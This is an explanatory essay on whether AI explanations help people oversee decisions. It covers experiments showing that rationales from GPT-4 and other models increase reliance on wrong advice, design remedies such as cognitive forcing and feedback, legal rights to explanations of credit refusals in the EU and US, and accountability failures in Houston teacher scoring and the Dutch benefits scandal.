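A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the effect of such reasons, conducted with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 health proposals to the next round. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

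Evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them than evaluators working alone, especially when the AI recommended rejection. They also made better decisions. Adding the rationale made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further.

An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, separates objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgment. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, providing a rationale did not significantly change how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale. Experts in the field were affected as much as other evaluators.

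This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because an evaluator can check a factual claim against the proposal but has nothing to check an opinion against. Records of mouse clicks also fit the argument. Evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode GPT-4 more often, particularly when they had a rationale. However, evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

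*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes what appears to be a later version of the research. That version reports that rationales "suppress productive overrides", in which evaluators reject a wrong recommendation, and substantially increased wrongful rejections. It is less favourable to rationales than the 2025 abstract because it reports an improvement in decisions only from bare recommendations. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without making decisions better than bare recommendations did.

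A rejection counted as wrongful if an independent expert panel judged the project promising, and the panel could be mistaken. Still, the result should worry lenders. A borrower's default reveals a wrongly approved loan, but nobody at the lender finds out about a wrongful refusal because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

Marusich and colleagues showed 320 participants GPT-4o's predictions about incomes and students, for which the right answers were known. Some participants saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive. The four groups were about equally accurate, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

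Reliance on the AI rose most with neutral explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would increase reliance. A plain reason seems to be persuasive enough, so a lender can't stop users from accepting wrong advice just by telling its language model to use a neutral tone.

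The persuasive styles may also have made participants less likely to outperform the AI. About 30% were more accurate than the AI when they saw predictions alone or neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% for persuasive explanations and 23.8% for extremely persuasive ones, though the difference was not significant. Participants also took longest to answer after reading extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so these times leave out much of the reading.

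### Explanations change which facts count

Feature attributions can affect a decision without any persuasive text, by changing how much weight people give each fact. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*. In the first, members of the public played the investment game mentioned in the previous section. In the second, property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German apartments. In both, people decided alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and attributions.

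The attributions changed how people weighed the information in front of them. They also changed people's general beliefs about which facts mattered, which then affected decisions in related tasks. People were more willing to learn from explanations that agreed with their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even build up.

Suppose a loan officer already believes missed payments show carelessness. An explanation that gives our applicant's missed payments a share of −95 will strengthen that belief, and the officer may then judge the next applicant more harshly, even on a type of loan the model was never trained on. An explanation showing that missed payments hardly mattered might have little effect on the same officer.

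This could make officers less useful as a check on the model. In the trial, the officers correctly judged 10 borrowers whom the model misjudged, presumably because they noticed different things or weighed them differently. If explanations teach officers to weigh facts exactly as the model does, the officers will start to make the model's mistakes.

### Who feels responsible

People may also check an AI's advice less when they feel the AI is responsible for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They could revise their first judgment after seeing an AI's advice, and about half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.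 Participants were not told how well they had done. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. The researchers then estimated how this rating was connected to abandoning a correct answer to follow wrong advice. An association of 0.2 means that when one measure is one standard deviation higher, the other tends to be 0.2 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the associations along a path of linked measures gives the strength of the whole path.

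| Path from perceived transparency to accepting wrong advice | Association |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

The direct path is negative, which suggests that finding the AI transparent helped people resist wrong advice. The other two paths outweigh this effect. People who found the AI transparent also tended to trust it and hold it responsible, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

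The experiment doesn't establish that trust or responsibility caused the over-reliance. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but participants formed their own views of the AI and reported them only at the end. Someone who had followed the AI for another reason might have called it responsible afterwards. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with accepting wrong advice (0.105), too weakly to rule out chance with 200 people. Perceived transparency was as strongly associated with accepting right advice (0.174) as with accepting wrong advice, so the clearest result is that people who found the AI transparent changed their answers to match it more often.

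The idea is still plausible, since earlier research cited by Matschak and colleagues shows that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision. But the threat of blame could also make some users avoid explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants acting as lenders did so when their bonuses depended on repayment.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

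If users accept advice without thinking, a lender could design its software to make them think first. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 participants. One made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people only the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so they may do least for the users who are least inclined to check the advice.

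Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. An officer who needs 15 minutes to judge a file would spend 25 hours on 100 files. The model might still make the decisions more accurate, but it would no longer save the lender any work. The lender could require a first judgment only for applicants near the cutoff, which would be quicker but would miss any large errors in the score.

Making a first judgment doesn't protect people completely either. Everyone in the car experiment made one, but over 12 cars they still switched from a correct answer to wrong advice about once on average, and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, or asking them to justify any change to their first answer. Both measures target responsibility directly, but the researchers did not test them, and writing a justification would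 make each case take longer.

### Partial explanations and evidence for both sides

De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, propose another forcing function, a partial explanation, which leaves out some information so that the user has to work it out. For example, the lender's software might show that something in the applicant's repayment history counted heavily towards the refusal, without naming the missed payments. The officer would have to open the file to find them, and might notice that one was the bank's mistake.

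This takes the officer more time, and they probably won't enjoy it. In the song recommender experiment that Miller described, people liked incomplete explanations least. The lender would also need to make the full explanation available afterwards, because the officer may have to give the applicant the reasons.

A different design removes the recommendation and gives evidence for and against each option. The officer might see that our applicant missed two payments but has a lower debt ratio than some approved borrowers, and would then have to weigh the two. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this approach. It cites an earlier experiment in which a similar design improved decisions without slowing them down. Its own results seem to have been less encouraging, although it still describes the design as worth exploring. Without a recommendation, people have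 no advice to over-rely on, but they also lose the benefit of following a model that is usually right.

### Stating uncertainty

A system can flag the cases that need checking so that users don't have to check every one. Suppose the model marks 30 of the 100 loans as uncertain, and these include 15 of its 20 mistakes. At the earlier figure of 20 minutes per check, an officer who checks only those 30 files finds 15 mistakes in 10 hours, or one every 40 minutes. Checking the other 70 files would take more than 23 hours and find only five more.

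There is some evidence that showing people a model's uncertainty helps. Marusich and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment of theirs made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a model was than when they saw its prediction alone. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues described in the previous section, explanations gave no benefit beyond that of a confidence figure. A confidence figure also takes much less time to read than a paragraph of explanation.

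The benefit depends on whether the stated uncertainty matches the model's actual mistakes. If the 20 mistakes were spread evenly over the 100 loans, the 30 marked files would contain only six of them, and the officer would wrongly assume that the other 70 files were safe. The tone of a written explanation cannot replace a tested measure of uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

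Warnings also have drawbacks. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to help people rely appropriately on a language model. According to Marusich and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures could reduce over-reliance but slowed decisions. They also cite evidence that reminding people a text is AI-generated reduces their trust in it, which is unhelpful when the text is correct.

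### Feedback on past decisions

A loan officer who never learns which borrowers repaid has little chance to discover when the model is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that participants in most experiments also lack such feedback. They re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the main task.

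The table shows how well people and AI performed together. A positive number means the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the assumptions of the analysis.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

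Explanations were associated with better joint performance in studies that gave feedback and worse performance in those that didn't, a difference of about 0.60. Without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations direct people's attention to relevant facts, and that feedback then teaches them when the AI's use of those facts is reliable.

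None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to measure its effect, so other differences between the studies could explain the apparent benefit of combining explanations with feedback. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues supplies 36 of the 65 results from feedback studies that used explanations. People and the AI were about equally accurate in that experiment, which makes it easier for them to do better together than either does alone, and they did so with or without explanations. This one experiment could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit.

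More recent evidence also suggests that adding feedback isn't enough. After every choice, Marusich and colleagues told participants whether they were right, but explanations still didn't improve accuracy. However, participants made only 20 predictions after their practice trials and might have needed more to learn where GPT-4o went wrong.

Feedback is slow in lending because a loan can take years to repay. Training on past loans would avoid the wait. Officers could judge each case, see the model's advice and explanation, and then find out whether the borrower had repaid. At five minutes each, 100 cases would take an officer just over eight hours. Berger and colleagues analysed performance rather than satisfaction, so their results don't show whether officers would welcome this training.

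The lender would do most of the work of training once, whereas a forcing function slows every decision, so training seems worth trying first. To test it, the lender could show the outcomes to a random half of the officers during training, then give all the officers a new set of past loans and count how often each group accepts wrong advice.

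## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

A lender can choose which explanations to show its loan officers, but the law gives it less choice about what to tell a refused applicant. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and Regulation B contains the Act's detailed rules.

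| Law | When it covers the refusal | Who explains | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A computer made the decision, or the decision drew strongly on a computed score | The lender, or the agency that computed the score | Within a month of a request, or three months for complex requests |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender used a high-risk AI system, and no other EU law gives the same right | The lender | No deadline in the article |
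| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | The lender | On request, under national rules that apply from 20 November 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender refused credit, by any method | The lender | Notice within 30 days of a completed application |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest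 the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to leave a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to refuse loans. It argued that the banks made the decisions, so Article 22 didn't apply to its scores. If that were right, only the bank would owe an explanation, and it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

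The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If our lender had bought the score of 410 from an agency and refused the loan because of it, the applicant could ask the agency for an explanation.

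The position is less clear if a loan officer reviews the file. Article 22 doesn't cover human decisions, and the decision is probably human if the officer often departs from the model's score, but probably not if the officer always follows it. The applicant's right can therefore depend on how much the officer relied on the model, which the applicant can't observe.

### What counts as meaningful information

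The SCHUFA judgment left open how much an explanation must contain. The main authority on that question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

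An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. According to the expert, the company had to disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

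The Court of Justice set a different standard. It compared several language versions of the GDPR and found that some use a word for "meaningful" that stresses usefulness or relevance, while others stress importance. It decided that these meanings complement each other, and held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" and show which of the person's data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

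The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Our lender could write:

> We used your income (40 thousand), your debt ratio (30%) and your two missed payments. Your score was 410, and we approve applicants who score 480 or above. With no missed payments you would have scored 490, and we would have approved the loan.

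This letter would probably be enough. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the underlying records under the general right of access in Article 15, and might then find that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake.

Some earlier national rulings required less explanation than the 2025 judgment. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning those that apply across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, because aggregate weights don't explain how the company reached one person's result. In that judgment, the Court also held that if Dun & Bradstreet had used a different profile from the one it sent CK, it had to explain the difference.

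### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country can't set a general rule in advance for how much of an explanation a person may see when a company thinks it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much to disclose.

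For example, our lender might want to keep its weights secret. An authority could examine the formula, confirm that it produces 410, and order the lender to disclose the effect of the missed payments but not the other weights. This would let someone independent check that the explanation was faithful without revealing the formula to competitors.

The procedure is so slow, though, that few people would pursue a refused loan to the end of it. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the Court's answer in February 2025, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna.

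### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. The European Commission publishes the current text on its AI Act Service Desk, under *Article 86*. The table applies the main phrases of the article's first paragraph to the refused loan.

| Phrase | Effect on the loan |
|---|---|
| "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" | The lender owes the explanation, even if another company built the model. A loan officer may have made the final decision. |
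| "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" | The annex lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the annex's second category, critical infrastructure. |
| "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" | A refused loan will usually meet this condition. |
| "they consider to have an adverse impact" | The applicant's own view counts, but the harm must concern health, safety or fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. |
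| "the role of the AI system" | The lender has to explain whether the score decided the case or an officer could override it. |
| "the main elements of the decision taken" | These probably include the missed payments, the cutoff of 480 and any reason the officer added. |

The second paragraph allows exceptions under EU or national law. The third limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it.

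The Act may not cover the loan formula, because its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The formula is probably not an AI system under the Act if a loan officer chose the numbers 500, 2, 3 and 40, but it might be if a training procedure produced them. The GDPR doesn't make this distinction.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a broad reading of Article 86. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise breaches of the Act and complain to the authority that enforces it. Such breaches could include biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

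BEUC's reading extends the Court's reasoning that an explanation under the GDPR has to help people use their other rights. This reading fits the phrase about the AI system's role, since an explanation of that role should show whether a person could intervene. The phrase "main elements of the decision" less clearly requires anyone to reveal problems with training data.

### Whether the EU postponed Article 86

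The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, now applies to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

The regulation amending the EU AI Act does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a separate start date, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) likewise concludes that the regulation does not change the dates of provisions it doesn't address.

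However, the postponement may limit the effect of Article 86 before December 2027. The right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so the list is enough to identify the systems it covers. A lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies.

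The lender could also rely on the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III starts only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86 too, so a lender that introduced its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might never owe an explanation under the Act. The preamble supports a narrower reading, because it describes the grace period mainly as a way to give suppliers of AI systems more time. Until a court decides, the applicant can't count on Article 86, even though its start date has passed.

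Applicants may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) identifies this as a right affected by the new regulation. Article 26(11) is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it applies from December 2027.

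### Why consumer loans may fall under another law

For consumer loans, the more useful right is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

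Górski points out that "involves" is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". Our applicant would have this right even if an officer had studied the file for an hour and only glanced at the score.

Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring, because its third paragraph limits the article to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, says the directive's data protection rules need to be complemented by the GDPR and the AI Act. The phrase "only to the extent" in Article 86(3) leaves some room for that view. If the directive already entitles our applicant to an explanation of the score's role and the main reasons for refusal, Article 86 adds nothing. It could still help someone outside the directive, such as a sole trader borrowing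 for a business.

Górski's conclusion also depends on the date. EU countries had to adopt their national rules by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026. A lender that refuses our applicant in October 2026 doesn't yet owe the Article 18(8) explanation. Under the older directive, which is still in force, a lender that refuses an application because of a database search must tell the consumer the search result and identify the database. That information could reveal the bank's mistake but wouldn't explain the score.

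National rules may also differ in detail. Muller noted that a German draft bill left the obligation to explain credit decisions unspecified.

### Reason codes in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress wanted this to discourage discrimination and to give applicants a chance to correct mistakes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the lender used AI.

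Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. In the notice, the lender must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. It isn't enough to tell the applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

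Lenders usually give these reasons as reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the factors that lowered a score. The commentary describes two ways to choose them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

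Suppose applicants near the cutoff have an average income of 50, a debt ratio of 40 and no missed payments, and that the averages for all applicants are 45, 25 and 0.5. Under the original loan formula, the comparisons are:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Near the cutoff | Points behind | All applicants | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +80 | +100 | 20 | +90 | 10 |
| Debt ratio | −90 | −120 | −30 | −75 | 15 |
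| Missed payments | −80 | 0 | 80 | −20 | 60 |

Missed payments are the first reason under both methods. If the lender compares our applicant with applicants near the cutoff, the second reason is income, and the debt ratio isn't a reason because our applicant did 30 points better on it. If the lender compares our applicant with all applicants, the second reason is the debt ratio. The regulation permits both methods, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully send our applicant different reasons.

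The lender then has to put the reasons into words. Regulation B's sample form includes "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which fits the missed payments. It also includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which would be wrong here because the formula doesn't include the size of the loan. Under the form's instructions, a lender can't tick the closest phrase if the listed reasons aren't the ones it used, so it would have to write its own.

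A notice can meet these rules and still contain much less than the letter suggested under the GDPR. The lender may write "debt ratio" without saying whether the ratio was too high or too low, and doesn't have to mention the cutoff or what would have changed the decision. If the lender found the missed payments in a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

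### Complex models and state laws

The commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own points. The extra rule deducts 30 points for a high debt ratio combined with a missed payment, so the lender has to decide how to divide those points between the two factors. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. Shapley values and integrated gradients gave our applicant different numbers but ranked the three inputs in the same order, so they would produce the same reason codes. In this example, the choice of comparison group affects the notice more than the choice of attribution method.

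The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. The second, from 2023, dealt with lenders that used the sample form's phrases when these didn't match their real reasons.

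The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before citing them. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

Some states have written their own rules on automated decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required a deployer to explain how far an AI system contributed to an adverse decision, and to let the person correct the data and appeal. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while they considered further changes, so an applicant would need to check the current text before relying on these rights.

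California completed regulations in September 2025 that let people ask about the logic and outcome of some automated decisions. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The state's privacy law also exempts personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so our applicant would probably learn more from the federal notice.

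### Whether the law should demand a justification

These laws mainly require lenders to disclose which factors counted in a decision. Górski thinks lenders should also have to justify the decision. He calls the result "regulatory fiction" when a lender gives only a technical explanation, because the lender complies on paper but the applicant learns nothing they can use.

He cites research in which people, including lawyers, saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP and were unsure how to interpret it. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and arguments, but some of these methods gave them text with highlighted words.

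Górski also argues that EU law already supports his position. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. He takes this to include the processing's social and legal context, but "significance and effects on the decision" could just mean how much the score mattered. His argument from official guidance on the GDPR is stronger. Under that guidance, companies should explain why they consider each category of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision, and both are questions of justification. He adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions involving automated processing.

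American law takes nearly the opposite position. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose the actual reason for a refusal (the commentary's example is the age of a car), even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to justify the connection in the notice.

CK's case supports starting with a technical explanation. She received information about a favourable score, while the phone company acted on an unfavourable one. An account of the procedure actually applied would have revealed the mismatch, but a well-argued letter about the importance of financial reliability would not.

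Each kind of answer also supports a different challenge. A technical explanation helps our applicant find a payment that the bank wrongly recorded as missed. But if the applicant missed both payments because the bank's computers failed, the lender's data and arithmetic are correct, so the applicant has to challenge the rule. If the lender justifies the deduction by saying that missed payments show unreliability, the applicant can reply that these two don't show it because the bank's failure caused them.

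The law could require both answers and connect them by making lenders justify the factors that a faithful explanation identifies. The lender then couldn't defend rejecting our applicant by citing unstable employment, because employment isn't in the formula. Since the formula has only three inputs, the lender could write three justifications and reuse them for every applicant, adding a response when someone raised an unusual circumstance. A lender with hundreds of inputs would have to write far more justifications, and might find inputs it couldn't defend, such as whether the applicant has a telephone.

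## Whether explanations make organisations accountable

A law can require a lender to send a rejected applicant a true and readable explanation without making the lender accountable for the refusal. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

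Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition of accountability fits a lender too. He argues that transparency isn't enough, because an organisation can publish information that no particular forum ever examines. An accountable organisation must also face possible consequences, such as fines or bad publicity.

In our example the lender is the actor, but the applicant makes a weak forum. They can ask questions, but they can't overrule the lender or punish it. An explanation therefore leads to a correction only through a series of steps:

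1. The applicant receives the explanation.
2. The applicant understands it.
3. The applicant finds an error.
4. The applicant can challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it.
5. That person corrects it.

If 80% of wrongly refused applicants got through each of the five steps, only 33% would obtain a correction (0.8⁵). If better explanations guaranteed the first two steps, the figure would rise to 51%, and if they guaranteed the third as well, to 64%. The remaining 36% would fail at the last two steps, which depend on who hears the challenge and what that person can do.

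### Houston: scores that teachers couldn't check

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district judged many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which a private company, SAS, calculated with secret software. The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

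According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district then wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of them left in each of three successive years.

The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them, but teachers couldn't use this explanation to find an error. Suppose a teacher's pupils gained 4.1 points less than expected, with a standard error of 2. Dividing the shortfall by the standard error gives −2.05, which is in the lowest category. If wrong data from other schools had raised the expected gain by 0.2 points, the correct result would be −1.95, one category higher, and the teacher couldn't detect the mistake from their own records. The teachers' expert had far more access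 to the code than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores, and the district didn't audit them.

The later steps were weak too. Texas law gave teachers a hearing at which they could cross-examine witnesses. But the union's president identified 12 members whose contracts had ended over low scores, and all 12 had resigned, retired or changed jobs without going through termination proceedings. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly recalculate the score. It said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report.

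The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the urine samples no longer existed, so nobody could retest them. The appeal court held that this was unfair. The judge reasoned that Houston's teachers likewise had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He didn't order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy that relies on it.

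This was a ruling before trial, and the teachers won only on procedure. The judge rejected their claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and their equal protection claim failed partly for the same reason. He also rejected their claim that the system was too vague, because the district had told teachers they could lose their jobs over a low score and had given them general information about how it measured their work. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers, which was on the winning side, said this ended dismissals based on value-added scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or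 able to meet the court's standard.

An explanation of the model would not have been enough. A list of attributions shows how the software got −2.05 from its data, but the teachers needed to know whether the data and the software were right. To check, they or someone independent needed the underlying data and code. The district also had to be willing to correct any errors they found.

### The Netherlands: officials who couldn't see the reasons

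From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran a risk model every month on applications for rent and childcare benefits. The model scored each application on how likely it was to contain errors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and decided what happened to the benefit.

However, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials could not see what information a score was based on. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the authority often didn't reply, and it consistently refused to clarify its decisions. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over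 the affair in 2021.

The parents wanted to know why the authority had picked them and why it had stopped their money. An explanation of the model would have answered only the first question. It could have shown officials years earlier that nationality was raising people's scores, which would have been valuable. But it wouldn't have told a parent which document was missing or made the repayment rules less harsh. Amnesty International itself lists harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law among the causes of the harm.

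The benefits agency later examined how its officials had treated the people the model selected. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no data on nationality in the sampled case files. An official who read a file carefully would therefore have seen no sign that nationality had contributed to its selection.

The study also gives some of the few hard numbers on how often people challenge such decisions:

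| | Number | Share of selected applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the model selected | nearly 93,000 | 100% |
| Benefit reduced or stopped | | 60–70% |
| Objections | 3,700 | 4% |
| Appeals | 334 | 0.4% |

Even if every objection came from someone whose benefit officials had reduced or stopped, people objected to only about 6% of those decisions. This could mean that most of the decisions were right, or that people didn't know what to object to. The counts don't show which is true or how many objections succeeded. They also don't measure how often people use the newer legal rights to an explanation, because these families were contesting benefit decisions, often without having received any explanation.

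Many people dropped out of the process before they could object. In a sample of 600 childcare cases, officials wrote to 448 applicants for more information, and 221 replied incompletely or not at all. Officials sent reminders to only 71 of those 221. The study faults the agency for each missing reminder because officials then went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

The agency concluded that officials had not treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways. In the comparison group for childcare, officials had sent even fewer reminders, 14 for 197 missing or incomplete replies. Two outside professors reviewed the work, but the agency was still studying itself, and it didn't judge whether the model had selected the right people or whether individual decisions were correct. If its conclusion is right, applicants faced much the same obstacles however they were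 selected, so explaining the model would not have removed those obstacles.

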